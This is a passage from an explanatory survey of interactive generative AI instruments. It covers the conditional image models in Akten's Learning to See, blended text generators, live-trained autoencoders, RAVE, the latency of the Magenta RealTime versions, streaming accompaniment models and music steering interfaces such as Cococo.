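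### Giving the network a picture to follow

A conditional generator takes a second input x besides the latent vector:

y = G(z, x)

In BigGAN, which generates pictures in about a thousand categories, x is a category label. The same z gives a dog with one label and a cat with another, although the categories sometimes mix, as when a tennis ball gets a puppy's eyes and nose. If x is a picture instead, it can come from a live camera, and nobody has to work with latent numbers.

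*Learning to See* works this way. It uses pix2pix, a network that learns to turn one picture into another from matching pairs, such as outline drawings of handbags and photographs of the same bags. Training pits two networks against each other: a generator produces pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. But nobody has a collection of crumpled cloths paired with matching ocean waves. Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson (2020), in *Learning to See*, solved this by making both halves of each pair from one photograph:

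1. The program scales a photograph of, say, the sea to a random size between 100 and 130 percent of what it needs, cuts out a random square, and may flip it. Seas get flipped only left to right, but pictures of deep space have no right way up. This square is the target.
2. It makes a grey copy of the target, shrinks it by a factor of 24, and enlarges it to full size again, which leaves a heavy blur.
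3. It changes the copy's brightness by up to 20 percent and its contrast by up to 15 percent.
4. The network trains to turn the blurred grey copy back into the target.

A square 512 pixels wide shrinks to about 21 by 21, which leaves only about 450 grey values from more than 780,000 colour values. The network has to supply all the colour and nearly all the detail. Each model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 photographs for 500,000 rounds of four pairs, so each photograph came up 200 to 400 times. Because of the random changes, the network almost never received the same pair twice, which discourages it from memorising the photographs.

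During a performance, the software applies the same grey conversion and blur to every camera frame. A cloth with a light fold then looks much like a blurred photograph of a breaking wave, so the network fills in foam and water. Akten trained hundreds of models with shrinking factors between 2 and 64 before settling on 24. If the blur is too weak, the cloth still looks like cloth, which is unlike anything the network trained on, and if it is too strong, the shape the person's hands gave the cloth disappears.

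The sliders change the camera picture before it reaches the network. One of them sets gamma, which darkens the middle greys but leaves black and white alone. If v is the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1, the new brightness is

v′ = v^γ

A middle grey of 0.5 becomes 0.25 when γ is 2 and 0.03 when γ is 5. The network receives this darker layout and fills it with things that were dark in its training photographs, so the waves have less foam, the fire burns lower and the clouds thin out. Darkening a finished picture of the sea in a photo editor would only turn the foam grey. Two other sliders, norm_low and norm_high, set the levels of the input on a scale from 0 to 255. In the model trained on images from the Hubble Space Telescope, a low norm_high gives a field of distant galaxies. As the performer raises it, larger and brighter galaxies appear, and then glowing clouds of gas. Another control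 swaps light and dark, which turns foam into water and flames into embers while the textures still look natural.

Other sliders affect shape. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which rounds off outlines in the camera picture. The generated waves or clouds then have smoother shapes but keep their fine texture, because the network adds the texture afterwards. Turning the blur off lets sharp edges through and causes ugly fine-grained artefacts. An edge detector reduces the camera picture to thin lines, and its two thresholds determine how many lines remain. Smoothing the picture before detecting edges removes stray lines, and blurring the lines afterwards gets rid of the artefacts.

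To isolate the effect of the sliders, Akten froze a single camera frame and changed only the settings. The results include seas from nearly calm to full of foam, which shows that the controls have a wide range and that their effects are easy to describe. Akten expects newcomers to learn them quickly, but this remains untested. Some changes required a programmer. If a picture needed the median filter before the edge detector instead of after it, Akten rewrote the code in a few seconds, but a visiting artist could not have done so.

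In *Learning to See*, a person controls the layout through the camera, but the network determines what each object turns into, so nobody can instruct it to treat cloth as petals. Akten found by accident that a headphone earpiece lying on a cloth came out as the centre of a flower, and then crumpled the cloth until it made better petals. The installation therefore offers visitors a dark cloth, a light cloth, and thick and thin cables with the plug cut off at one end, so they can add a plain line or one ending in a blob. The models change every 30 seconds, but the skills carry over from flowers to fire. Some visitors left after a few seconds, while others spent many minutes arranging a bouquet.

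Drawing also works if the model is trained on edges instead of blur. In earlier web demonstrations of pix2pix, people had to finish a drawing, submit it and wait about a second. With a camera over the paper, the picture changes as the pen moves. Other artists built similar systems with their own material. The roboticist Patrick Tresset used thousands of drawings by robots he had built, and would cover part of a sketch with his hand to see how the result changed. Scott Eaton, an expert in anatomy, trained models on thousands of his own photographs of the human body. The models fill his pen lines with shaded flesh, which changes when he crumples the paper.

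Producing better pictures reduces speed. A year after *Learning to See*, a successor to pix2pix could produce pictures of up to 2048 by 1024 pixels. On Akten's graphics card it ran at 5 frames per second at 512 by 512, while the modified older network reached 15, so Akten kept the older one.

### Intervening before the output is finished

Networks such as StyleGAN2 and pix2pix produce a whole picture at once, but a text generator like the one Akten used writes one character at a time, so a person can steer it in the middle of a word.

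The text system contains about two dozen small networks, each trained on one kind of writing, such as Jane Austen, the King James Bible, love songs or the source code of Linux. For every new character c, each network computes a probability, and the program takes a weighted average:

p(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

The performer sets the weights, which add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "static unsigned lo". The Linux network might give "n", which would spell "long", a probability of 90 percent and "v" 1 percent, while the love-song network gives "v" 80 percent and "n" 10 percent. With equal weights, "n" gets 50 percent and "v" about 40. With 90 percent of the weight on Linux, "v" drops to about 9 percent. The program then picks a character at random according to the combined probabilities and passes it to all the networks, so they continue from the same text. With equal weights, the system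 once wrote "static unsigned love".

Akten could not see any difference in the text when a weight changed by much less than a quarter, so exact sliders were unnecessary. In the gestural version, the styles form a circle on a touchscreen, and each style's weight depends on how close the finger is to it. A third version uses an infrared sensor to follow a fingertip in the air. Akten and the composer and performer Jennifer Walshe imagined a concert in which a synthetic voice reads the text aloud while the performer conducts it without looking at a screen.

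The text appears at 10 to 20 characters per second, while the interface runs separately at a steady 60 frames per second. Because the networks take a variable amount of time, a display tied to them would stutter and make the gestures feel unreliable. The performer controls how the text sounds but can't choose its topics, for example to add rain or remove love. Visitors to a demonstration at a 2016 machine learning conference had reactions ranging from "This is so awesome" to asking what it was for.

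The earlier sketching system tried something similar with lines. A simulated pen can go forward or turn, with 14 possible moves at each step in one configuration. Before each move, the program tries out hundreds of random continuations. An image classifier scores how much each resulting drawing looks like what the person asked for, and the pen makes the most promising move. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is also used in game-playing programs. A person was meant to push the pen aside or add lines, such as a cat's tail, and the next round of trials would account for the change.

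The best classifiers turned out to be bad at guiding the pen. A crude classifier of handwritten digits, right about 90 percent of the time, guided it to a recognisable 3. Inception-v3, a far more powerful network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, guided it to a scribble that the network classified as a meerkat with 100 percent confidence. The network had learned to tell photographs of meerkats from other photographs, but not to reject scribbles. Akten gave up on the method before developing the controls much further. Google's Sketch-RNN, which came out the following year, learned directly from a collection of more than 50 million drawings and could finish a drawing of a cat that a person had begun.

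### Playing the training process

The network in *Hello World* starts with random settings, called weights, and learns during the performance. It is an autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a short latent vector and tries to rebuild the picture from it. For every camera frame, the program rebuilds one picture and corrects the weights once. It ran at 10 to 20 frames per second on a laptop and 30 to 60 on a desktop.

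The most important fader is the learning rate η, which sets the size of the corrections. In the simplest form of training, the program changes each weight w by a step against the gradient g, the slope of the error:

w ← w − ηg

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is w²/2, which forms a valley with its lowest point at 0. The gradient is w, so each step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − η. At η = 0.5, the distance to the bottom halves with each step. At η = 2, the weight jumps back and forth across the valley forever, and at η = 2.1, each jump is 10 percent bigger than the last. A real network has many weights and a valley that changes with every camera frame, so the limit on η varies, but the network behaves in much the same way.

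Akten performs close to that limit. The rebuilt picture flashes between too bright and too dark, or between opposite colours, while the face in front of the camera remains roughly visible. Raising momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes the jumps grow until the picture loses all structure. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, restores the structure. *Learning to See* (2017), the artist's page on memo.tv, calls such episodes "controlled explosions" and describes them as easy and fun to find with faders. They would be hard to find by typing in values and restarting, because the interesting region is narrow and depends on several settings at once.

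Plain gradient descent was the least stable of the available training methods and the easiest to perform with. Adam, a widely used alternative, adjusts its own step sizes to prevent wild jumps, which helps an engineer who wants a finished model but hinders a performer who wants to cause those jumps.

The other way to play is to move in front of the camera. Akten held one arm upright until the network had learned it, then turned it sideways. The arm vanished from the rebuilt picture and faded back in as the network learned its new position. After Akten put down a red telephone, the picture still showed one in the empty hand for a while. A network that trains only on the current frame forgets an object within seconds, so the program also stores earlier frames (2,048, for example) and mixes a few of them into the training at random.

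*Learning to See* grew out of this program and can also train while it runs. Akten switched off this live training because performers could no longer tell whether a change in the picture came from their own actions or from the training.

### Neural sound as an instrument

The same techniques apply to sound. GANSynth (2019) blends the tone colours of different instruments by interpolating between the latent vectors of short recordings. *Neural audio instruments* (2025) uses "neural audio" for networks that directly output sound in real time in response to a player's actions.

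Sound leaves much less time for computing than images do. A digital recording typically has 44,100 samples per second, so early networks, which calculated one sample at a time, had about 23 microseconds for each if they were to keep up with playback. Jukebox, which produced whole songs with singing from compressed codes in 2020, took hours per song. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, trace playable neural sound to a separate line of research. It began with differentiable signal processing in 2020, which builds conventional sound-processing components into a trainable network, and RAVE in 2021.

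RAVE is an autoencoder, like the network in *Hello World*, but for sound. Its encoder turns incoming audio into a stream of latent vectors, and its decoder turns them back into audio. A player can sing into it and hear the melody in the sounds RAVE was trained on, which makes the voice a kind of conditioning. A player can also skip the encoder and set the latent vectors with faders or a gesture model, as Vigliensoni does.

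A musician who wants a network of their own sounds has to collect recordings and train it, as Eaton did with photographs. *Neural audio instruments* argues that this makes playing music less physical. Digital instruments already separate the controller from whatever makes the sound, and many give the fingers nothing to feel. Neural audio adds the abstract work of data collection, training and theory. But the article also argues that the opacity of these networks can have the opposite effect, because players have no named settings to reason about and must explore with their hands and ears, much as they would with an acoustic instrument.

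That is plausible as long as the network responds consistently, and Akten's discovery of the earpiece flower fits the argument. The article is theoretical and draws on its authors' five years of building such instruments. They counted only a handful of complete ones in the research literature by 2025, although companies had begun to sell neural effects and plug-ins.

Delay is a more immediate problem. An autoencoder reduces computation by producing many samples from each latent vector, but its encoder may have to wait for a block of sound to arrive before compressing it. At 44,100 samples per second, a block of 2,048 samples takes 46 milliseconds to arrive, and the network's computation adds to that. A 46-millisecond delay would be less than one frame in *Learning to See* at 15 frames per second, but it is more than four times the 10-millisecond limit that Wessel and Wright proposed for musical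 instruments. A player who sets the latent numbers directly avoids this wait because there is no incoming sound to collect.

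## How do live music models follow a performer, and how quickly?

When someone sings into RAVE, the network generates the sound but takes the melody from the singer. A live music model generates the melody too. It streams complete music, often with several instruments, and keeps going even if nobody touches the controls, so the performer steers music that is already playing.

*Live Music Models*, which introduced the term, sets three requirements. The model must generate audio at least as fast as the audio plays. It must stream causally, meaning each new stretch of sound depends only on the controls and output up to that moment. It must also respond quickly to its controls, although the paper gives no limit in milliseconds.

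The real-time factor is the number of seconds of audio a model generates per second of computing. A model with a factor below 1 generates audio more slowly than it plays, so the music will be interrupted. Magenta, Google's project on machine learning for musicians, reports that its model Magenta RealTime generates two seconds of audio in 1.25 seconds on a free cloud processor, a factor of 1.6.

A model with a high factor can still respond slowly, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out. A program that computes a minute of music in 30 seconds has a factor of 2. If it accepts new instructions only once a minute, a performer could wait more than a minute to hear a change.

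### Building a stream from two-second chunks

Google released Magenta RealTime in 2025 with public weights, so people can run it themselves and train it further on their own music. A more powerful related model, Lyria RealTime, runs on Google's servers.

Like RAVE, Magenta RealTime works with compressed sound. A separate network, called a codec, divides sound into 25 frames per second and describes each frame with tokens, whole numbers that point to entries in learned tables of 1,024 patterns. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each further token corrects part of the remaining error. The full codec uses 64 tokens per frame, but Magenta RealTime generates only the first 16, or 400 tokens per second, to keep up with playback.

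A language model predicts these tokens much as a text model predicts words. It works in chunks of two seconds:

1. The program takes the last ten seconds of output and keeps only the first four tokens of each frame, which gives 1,000 tokens of context.
2. It converts the user's prompts into a few more tokens that describe the desired style.
3. From the context and the style, the model generates 800 tokens, enough for the next two seconds.
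4. The codec turns these tokens into sound. The new chunk joins the context, and the oldest one drops out.

The model learned this from about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music, cut into 12-second clips. In training, it had to generate the last two seconds of each clip from the first ten. Ten seconds of context is enough to keep a groove or a chord progression going, but not enough for the model to bring back a chorus from a minute ago.

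### Steering with prompts

A prompt can be a recording as well as text. A network called MusicCoCa converts either kind into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and the blend is a weighted average of the embeddings m₁, m₂ and so on:

c = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

If "techno" has a weight of 3 and a flute recording has a weight of 1, techno contributes 75 percent of the average. Because the program divides by the total weight, doubling every weight changes nothing, and adding a prompt reduces the others' share even if the user doesn't move their sliders.

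*Live Music Models* tested this steering on 128 pairs of prompts, such as "Lo-Fi Hip Hop" and "Bagpipes". The mixture moved from one prompt to the other over 60 seconds, in ten-second steps. The researchers converted the generated music back into embeddings and measured how closely these matched the mixture. The match stayed strong throughout, dipping slightly in the middle. It was weaker at the end because the context carried elements of the old style forward.

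The test shows that the music follows the steering signal, as measured by the same kind of embedding that provides the signal. It doesn't establish whether a listener would hear bagpipes at the right moment. Because each step lasts ten seconds, it also doesn't show how well the model follows a performer who changes direction every few seconds.

Lyria RealTime adds controls for tempo, key, brightness and note density, and can silence the drums, the bass or the other instruments. To train these controls, the team analyzed the recordings with software such as a beat tracker, which estimated each tempo. The model predicts a value for every control before it predicts the sound. The user's setting shifts the probabilities of the control's values, and if the user leaves a control alone, the model fills in a plausible value. According to Google DeepMind's *Lyria RealTime API*, the musician Toro y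 Moi improvised with the model on stage at a Google conference in 2025, using the knobs of a MIDI controller.

In a user study, five music enthusiasts explored Lyria RealTime through an interface called MusicFX DJ for about 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions. Several compared the unbroken stream to making music with others or building up loops. One said it was "not so different from playing with other people". They liked the small variations that the model introduced unprompted, although one participant was sorry to lose melodies that suddenly vanished and could not be brought back.

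The participants felt they could steer the music broadly but not precisely. One found the model extremely accurate with one or two prompts and less predictable with more. Another had good control over the initial sound but much less over later adjustments, when an added prompt could take over the whole track. The averaging formula may partly explain this, since each new prompt weakens all the old ones. Five people are too few to establish how common these impressions are. The researchers asked participants to treat the tool as an "interactive radio", so nobody had to hit a cue or play in time. None of the interview questions concerned delay.

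### Playing into the stream

Prompts are awkward for a guitarist whose hands are busy. *Live Music Models* therefore describes audio injection, which lets a person steer Magenta RealTime by playing. Before the model generates each chunk, the program mixes the player's sound into the model's recent output and gives the model this mixture as context. The model's loudspeaker plays only the new output, not the injected sound. The model continues the music as if its earlier output had included the guitar, and may repeat the guitar's phrase, vary it, or pick up only its harmony or loudness.

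To control the strength of this influence, the program computes the scores of possible next tokens twice, once with the player's sound in the context and once without it:

score = (1 + w) × score with player − w × score without player

Suppose a token scores 2 with the player's sound and 1 without it. If w is 2, its final score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. A token that scores 1 both times stays at 1. Raising w therefore favours tokens that the player's sound made more likely. The program can also turn the latest input into an audio prompt, so a guitar in the room pushes the overall style towards guitar music.

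Delay leaves a gap in the player's part of the context. In the team's tests, several seconds passed between input and output, so only about seven seconds of playing were available to mix with the latest ten seconds of music. In "free" mode, the program leaves the end of the context without the player's audio. This weakens the player's influence, because the most recent context tends to matter most, and it can cut a phrase off in the middle. In "looper" mode, the program fills the gap with what the person played one loop earlier, which is four seconds for an eight-beat loop at 120 beats per minute. The player's audio then fills the whole context, but the music must repeat at a fixed tempo and the player has to think one loop ahead. Some musicians who tried prototypes found audio injection inspiring, while others found it too unpredictable.

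### Where the delay comes from

Magenta RealTime reads the prompts only when it starts a new chunk. If a performer moves a slider at a random moment, the change waits up to two seconds to be read, or one second on average. The performer hears it only after the model has computed the chunk and any audio queued ahead of it has played.

If the program starts computing each chunk when the previous one begins to play, the new chunk is ready after 1.25 seconds but can't play until the two seconds are up. A change by the performer waits an average of one second for the next computation to start, then two seconds for that chunk to play. The average delay is therefore 3 seconds, with a range of two to four. Magenta gives the control latency of this version as about 3 seconds, which fits the calculation. Starting the computation at the last possible moment would reduce the average to 1 + 1.25 = 2.25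 seconds, but any delay in computing would then leave a gap in the music.

Google DeepMind promises a delay of at most two seconds between a control change and its effect in Lyria RealTime, whereas *Live Music Models* gives "two or more seconds" for both systems. With two-second chunks, a change made just after a chunk starts is delayed by almost two seconds before the system begins computing a chunk that uses it. Keeping the total delay within two seconds would therefore require shorter chunks or almost instant computation.

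Shorter chunks reduce the wait for the next chunk, a delay that faster processors can't remove. But in version 1 of Magenta RealTime, part of the network has to process the entire context before the first new token can appear, and longer chunks spread that computation over more music. Magenta RealTime 2, which Magenta released in June 2026, stores intermediate results for recent frames and generates one 40-millisecond frame at a time, so a performer's change waits an average of 20 milliseconds for the next frame.

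The steps are 50 times shorter than before, but control latency fell only about 15-fold, to roughly 200 milliseconds. The rest of the delay comes from computing the tokens, turning them into sound, the input and output buffers, and external components such as audio hardware. If the computer handles one frame at a time, it must finish each within 40 milliseconds to keep up with playback. Waiting and computing would then take at most 60 milliseconds on average, leaving about 140 for everything outside the model. Shortening the frames further would therefore reduce latency only slightly.

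Version 2 also runs on a laptop. Its larger model has 2.4 billion parameters (trained settings) and needs one of the faster recent MacBooks. The smaller one has 230 million and runs on any MacBook with an Apple processor. Both respond to notes as well as prompts. In "Auto-Strum" mode, the performer holds down a chord and the model controls when it is struck. With the mode off, the performer also controls when each note begins.

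### Is 200 milliseconds quick enough?

Version 2 is slow compared with an ordinary instrument. Its delay is ten times the delay that spoiled a percussive instrument in Jack and colleagues' experiment, and twice what musicians playing over a network tolerated even with a piano sound. Neither experiment involved a live music model, so the comparison is indirect, but the gap is too large for differences in method to explain.

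Magenta trained version 2 to follow individual drum hits, but found direct drum control infeasible because of the response time. At 120 beats per minute, a sixteenth note lasts 125 milliseconds, so a drum hit that arrives 200 milliseconds late lands after the next sixteenth. The finished version uses the drum-hit training only to switch the drums off.

Uneven delay is a separate problem. Version 2 receives its note controls as one set of values per 40-millisecond frame, with no record of when in the frame a key was pressed. Two keystrokes in the same frame therefore register as simultaneous. A key pressed just before a frame starts registers almost immediately, while one pressed just after waits up to 40 milliseconds longer. In Jack and colleagues' experiment, a variation of 3 milliseconds either way was enough to be disruptive. Note timing accurate to one frame is therefore coarse by a percussionist's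 standards, even if the rest of the system adds no variation.

The same delay matters far less for a style slider. Performers don't expect one style to become another within a sixteenth note, and the context makes such changes gradual anyway. Even three seconds may be acceptable to someone blending styles like a DJ, if they can plan ahead. With version 1 they can't plan precisely, because the delay depends on when in the two-second cycle they move the slider.

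Musicians who play together also rely on prediction. A bassist anticipates the drummer's next beat, because a note played after hearing it would be late. An accompaniment model could likewise start its note early enough to cancel its own delay, if it can predict what the player will do.

### What is lost without hearing ahead

In *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how hard live accompaniment is. They trained a series of models to add one instrument to a recording, and varied how much of the recording each model received before it had to produce a sound, which they call future visibility. At +1 second, the model receives the recording up to one second beyond the moment it is accompanying, which is impossible in a live duet. At 0, it receives everything up to that moment. At −1 second, it has to predict one second ahead.

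A live system must predict ahead by at least its total delay plus a margin for jitter. If the delay is 150 milliseconds and can grow by 50, the model must predict at least 200 milliseconds ahead.

The models were trained on Slakh2100, 145 hours of multitrack music rendered from MIDI files with software instruments. Wu and colleagues generated 1,024 ten-second accompaniments per model and rated them with COCOLA, a network that scores how well two pieces of audio fit together. The original accompaniments scored 61.3, and accompaniments taken at random from other songs scored 47.9. The last column below shows where each model's score falls between these two values.

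| Future visibility | COCOLA score | Position between random (0%) and original (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 s | 50.3 | 17% |
| −0.2 s | 50.5 | 19% |
| −0.1 s | 50.8 | 21% |
| 0 | 52.3 | 32% |
| +0.1 s | 55.0 | 53% |
| +1 s | 55.6 | 57% |
| Whole recording, offline model | 60.4 | 94% |

Most of the gain comes between 0 and +0.1 seconds, probably because that is enough to include the start of the note or chord that the model has to match. Giving these models audio from much further ahead adds little. The offline model in the last row has a different design, so its access to the whole recording does not fully explain its lead.

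A second test explains the low scores. Wu and colleagues gave the models a recording from the wrong song. At −0.2 seconds and below, the accompaniment fitted the right song no better than the wrong one, so the models were continuing their own part without responding to the player.

The usual training method encourages this. During training, the model continues a real accompaniment, for example ten seconds of a real guitar part, which already reveals the key, tempo and style, so the model can predict the next token well from the guitar alone. In performance, it has to continue its own guitar part, and any mistake it makes affects its next prediction. Researchers call this mismatch between training and performance exposure bias.

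In a listening study, 24 people compared pairs of accompaniments. They clearly preferred the model at 0 to the one at −1 second, which confirmed that predicting a second ahead makes the accompaniment worse. They did not clearly prefer the model at +1 second to the one at 0, so the study did not confirm that hearing ahead makes it better. The study used an earlier set of models, which had an easier task because they always received all the other instruments.

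### Two ways to keep time

In *LiveBand*, Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of live accompaniment to the training method, whereas *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* might suggest that the model needs information from the future. Their generator receives only the player's music and random noise, never its own earlier output, so it cannot learn to depend on error-free earlier output that it would not have in a live performance. As in pix2pix, the generator is trained against a second network. This network scores whole accompaniments of about 12 seconds together with the music they accompany, so a slightly early note is penalized little if the passage as a whole fits.

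LiveBand predicts about 93 milliseconds ahead. On Slakh2100, its beat-alignment score was 0.64, compared with 0.30 for a model from Wu and colleagues that did not have to predict ahead. When predicting one second ahead, LiveBand scored 0.60, the same as the original accompaniments. Over 20 seconds, LiveBand's scores held steady or improved, while most of the other model's scores got worse.

A model can match the originals on this measure without matching the musicians' playing, because the score rewards tight synchronisation and real players sometimes leave the beat on purpose. In a listening test with 19 completed sessions, people rated from 1 to 5 how well the accompaniment fitted. LiveBand got 3.4, the earlier model 2.2 and the originals 4.1. For sound quality, LiveBand got 2.6 and the originals 3.9.

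On a consumer graphics card, LiveBand takes 44 milliseconds per step on average, well within its limit of 93 milliseconds. The median is 30 milliseconds, so some steps take much longer than most. Pasini and colleagues do not report the slowest step, so it is unclear whether the music would ever drop out on stage.

Bretz, Soydaner and Plaat (2026), in *Silent Metronome*, solve the timing problem by giving the model the beat directly. For every frame, the model receives two numbers based on φ, the fraction of the current beat that has passed:

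sin(2πφ) and cos(2πφ)

At the start of a beat, the sine and cosine are 0 and 1. A quarter of the way through they are 1 and 0, and halfway through they are 0 and −1. The sine alone would be 0 both at the start and halfway through, but the pair is different at every point in the beat and changes smoothly from one beat to the next. Two more numbers represent the position in the bar in the same way.

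Their model scored 0.13 for beat alignment without this signal and 0.38 with it. Training the model to predict its own future tokens and other musical features raised the score to 0.43. A model given a full second of future audio but no metronome scored only 0.27. Giving the model the tempo and time signature without the position in the beat hardly helped, with a score of 0.14. A performer who knows the tempo can still come in at the wrong moment. These scores can't be compared with LiveBand's, because the two papers use different codecs and scoring procedures.

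Bretz and colleagues took a perfect metronome for this experiment from the MIDI files behind the recordings. On stage, a click track or music software could supply one, and many bands already play to a click, but the performer then has to follow the metronome too. If a singer holds back before a chorus, the metronome keeps its tempo, and Bretz and colleagues leave open how the model would respond. Drum parts gained most from the metronome and reached 94 percent of the originals' score, while harmonic parts such as piano and guitar reached only 71 percent.

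All these tests used finished recordings in place of a live player. Human musicians constantly adjust to each other, but a recording doesn't speed up when the accompaniment rushes or stop when the accompaniment goes wrong. Wu and colleagues also note that polished recordings contain few of the mistakes and recoveries that could teach a model to adjust.

### Playing 320 milliseconds ahead

On 8 December 2026, Magenta (2026) released Magenta RealTime 3, which accompanies live audio on a MacBook. The player can use an instrument, a voice or the output of music software, and can choose the style and role of the accompaniment, such as bass or drums. The player doesn't need a click track. Like version 2, the model works in 40-millisecond frames. For each frame of output, it uses the player's sound only up to eight frames earlier, so it always predicts 320 milliseconds ahead. This gives the computer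 time to process the input, generate the frame and turn it into sound by the moment the frame is meant for.

This keeps the accompaniment on the beat as long as the player does what the model predicts, but it does not speed up the response to unexpected changes. At 120 beats per minute, an eighth note lasts 250 milliseconds. If a guitarist changes chord without warning on a beat, the next 320 milliseconds of accompaniment are already fixed, so the old chord may continue past the following eighth note. Version 3 therefore stays in time better than a 200-millisecond delay would allow, but it reacts later than version 2.

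In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models that predicted 200 milliseconds or more ahead did not follow the player. Magenta says its training counters both this problem and the opposite one, following the input too literally. To discourage copying, Magenta trains the model on pairs of parts that share no instruments and gives it a label for the role it should play. For example, if the input is a piano and the label is "drums", repeating the piano part would not produce the required drum part.

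Magenta changes the training to keep the model from relying on its own past output, in part by adding noise to the decoder, the part of the network that continues the accompaniment. This presumably works because the noise makes past output less useful for predicting the next frame, so the model relies more on the player's sound. Rewarding the model for fitting the player would not be a simple fix. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a jamming model trained with rewards that learned to produce repetitive music, because repetition fits well enough. Further training with a second network that judges the output reduced the repetition.

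Magenta also examined how version 3 keeps time. Among the 3,072 numbers that carry information through the network at each step, it found two pairs that trace a circle in time with the music, much like the sine and cosine in *Silent Metronome*, although nobody had supplied them. One pair follows the player's beat and the other follows the model's own. In a demonstration, a piano slowly speeds up while the model plays drums. When the drums switch to a half-time feel, the model's pair slows to half speed while the player's pair continues as before. This is good evidence that the model represents the two beats separately, but it doesn't show how accurately the drums are timed.

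Local Model Watch's *「magenta-realtime-3」リアルタイム音楽生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release, reports that the developers will publish evaluation figures in a later technical report. For now, the evidence consists of demonstrations and the team's sessions with the violinist Charles Yang. Early prototypes imitated Yang's playing too much, so the team pushed the model towards more musical back-and-forth. Yang then performed with it at a Google event. The performance began with an improvised duet in which violin and model played independent lines, then continued over layers of accompaniment.

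## Which interface methods keep the person in control?

When Charles Yang improvises on the violin with Magenta RealTime 3, his playing also controls the system. This is implicit control, in which a system interprets a person's ordinary playing. Explicit control uses a dedicated input, such as a slider, a menu or a prearranged signal. Magenta RealTime 3 also offers explicit control by letting the player choose the style and role of the accompaniment.

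In *A Design Space for Live Music Agents*, Kim, Brade and colleagues (2026) surveyed 184 systems that make or respond to music in real time. They found 36 in research papers they had picked as central to the field, 117 in papers from a search that returned 731 candidates, and 31 on YouTube, where they checked the first 20 results for each search phrase. They classified each system on 31 questions, such as who it is for and how people control it. Two people classified 19 of the systems separately and agreed about 90 percent of the time, but only one person classified each of the others.

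| Question | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| How do people control the system? | Implicitly 65%, not at all 4% |
| What can they influence? | Musical material 73%, overall style 38%, the system's high-level behaviour 21%, tempo, metre or key 17% |
| Who takes the initiative? | The person, with the system reacting, 60%; both 37%; the system 3% |

A system can belong to several categories at once. The four shares for what people can influence add up to 149 percent, so the average system falls into about one and a half of these categories. The share of systems with explicit control can also exceed the 31 percent left over in the first row, because some systems, such as Magenta RealTime 3, would count as both implicit and explicit.

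High-level behaviour includes how independently a system acts and what role it plays in an ensemble. Most of these systems therefore let a performer influence the notes but not the system's independence. The survey covers only systems that learn or behave unpredictably, so it leaves out synthesizers with fixed, hand-written mappings. It also counts what designers have built, so a common method may still work badly.

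### Sliders, drawn lines and a brush

A direct handle links something a person can move to a quality of the output. It is usually a slider, but some systems in the survey let the user draw the rise and fall of a melody, and the model supplies notes that follow the line. Another system gives novices eight buttons to play an 88-key keyboard, so they can move the melody up or down but can't choose a particular note.

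*Calliphony* uses a calligraphy brush as the controller. A motion sensor on the brush measures how fast it rotates, and software adds up the rotation. Each time the total reaches a threshold, a music model called Notochord generates the next note. If the threshold were 30 degrees, a brush turning at 60 degrees per second would produce two notes per second, and one turning at 240 would produce eight. A still brush produces silence. The calligrapher therefore controls the rhythm, while the model supplies the pitch and loudness of each note.

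Fast strokes also bring in chords, a bass and a second melody, which stop only when the speed falls below a lower threshold than the one that started them. If they started at 100 degrees per second and stopped at 80, a brush wavering around 100 would not keep switching them on and off. The gap prevents the flicker that the nearest-neighbour instrument had when the hand rested at the boundary between two notes.

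The sensor can't detect pressure, ink, or how much of the brush touches the surface, so a heavy stroke sounds like a light one if the brush turns at the same speed. After one of the designers gave a five-minute performance at an art event, some audience members asked whether pressure and the shape of the strokes affected the music. These informal comments are the only evidence from anyone outside the project, and no other calligrapher has tested the brush.

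### Steering tools for novice composers

Named sliders have been tested more thoroughly. Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020), in *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, began by watching 11 novices compose with a model that completes a four-part piece from a few notes. The novices got too much music at once. One novice could hear that a passage sounded wrong but couldn't find the note responsible. The model's additions could also be harmonious but unsuitable, as when a participant wrote a dark, suspenseful motif and got back music suited to an upscale restaurant.

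The team then built Cococo, an editor for two-bar pieces in four voices, with four kinds of steering tool:

- Voice Lanes let the user mark which voices the model may fill in, and for which beats.
- Two sliders run from "conventional" to "surprising" and from happy (major) to sad (minor).
- Another slider makes the new notes more or less like an example the user has selected.
- The model offers several alternatives, three by default, which the user can hear in place before choosing one.

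The "surprising" slider changes a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each note's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose only two notes are possible, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. At T = 1/2, the middle of the slider, they become 94 and 6 percent. At T = 2, the "surprising" end, they become 67 and 33 percent. At the other end, where T = 1/8, the more likely note comes up practically every time.

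The mood slider multiplies the model's probabilities by a set of preferences:

new probability ∝ model's probability × preference

For "sad", the program finds the minor chord that best fits the music at that moment and makes its notes more likely. Suppose that chord is C minor (C, E flat and G), and the model gives E a 60 percent chance, G 30 and E flat 10. If the slider makes the notes of C minor count four times as much, E drops to 27 percent, G rises to 55 and E flat to 18. E flat, the note that would make the chord sound minor, is still the least likely of the three. Because the slider only adjusts the model's probabilities, the result usually still fits the surrounding music, but the user may have to try more than once.

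Twenty-one people who had played an instrument but had little or no experience of composing tested these tools. Each wrote two pieces inspired by a picture, spending 15 minutes with Cococo and 15 with a similar editor that lacked the steering tools but still let them erase any passage and have the model refill it. They then rated both editors on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Without steering tools | Cococo |
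|---|---|---|
| I could control the system | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| I could understand the system | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| I could express my creative goals | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| The composition felt like mine | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| The composition felt complete | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Effort required | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| The composition felt unique | 5.0 | 5.1 |

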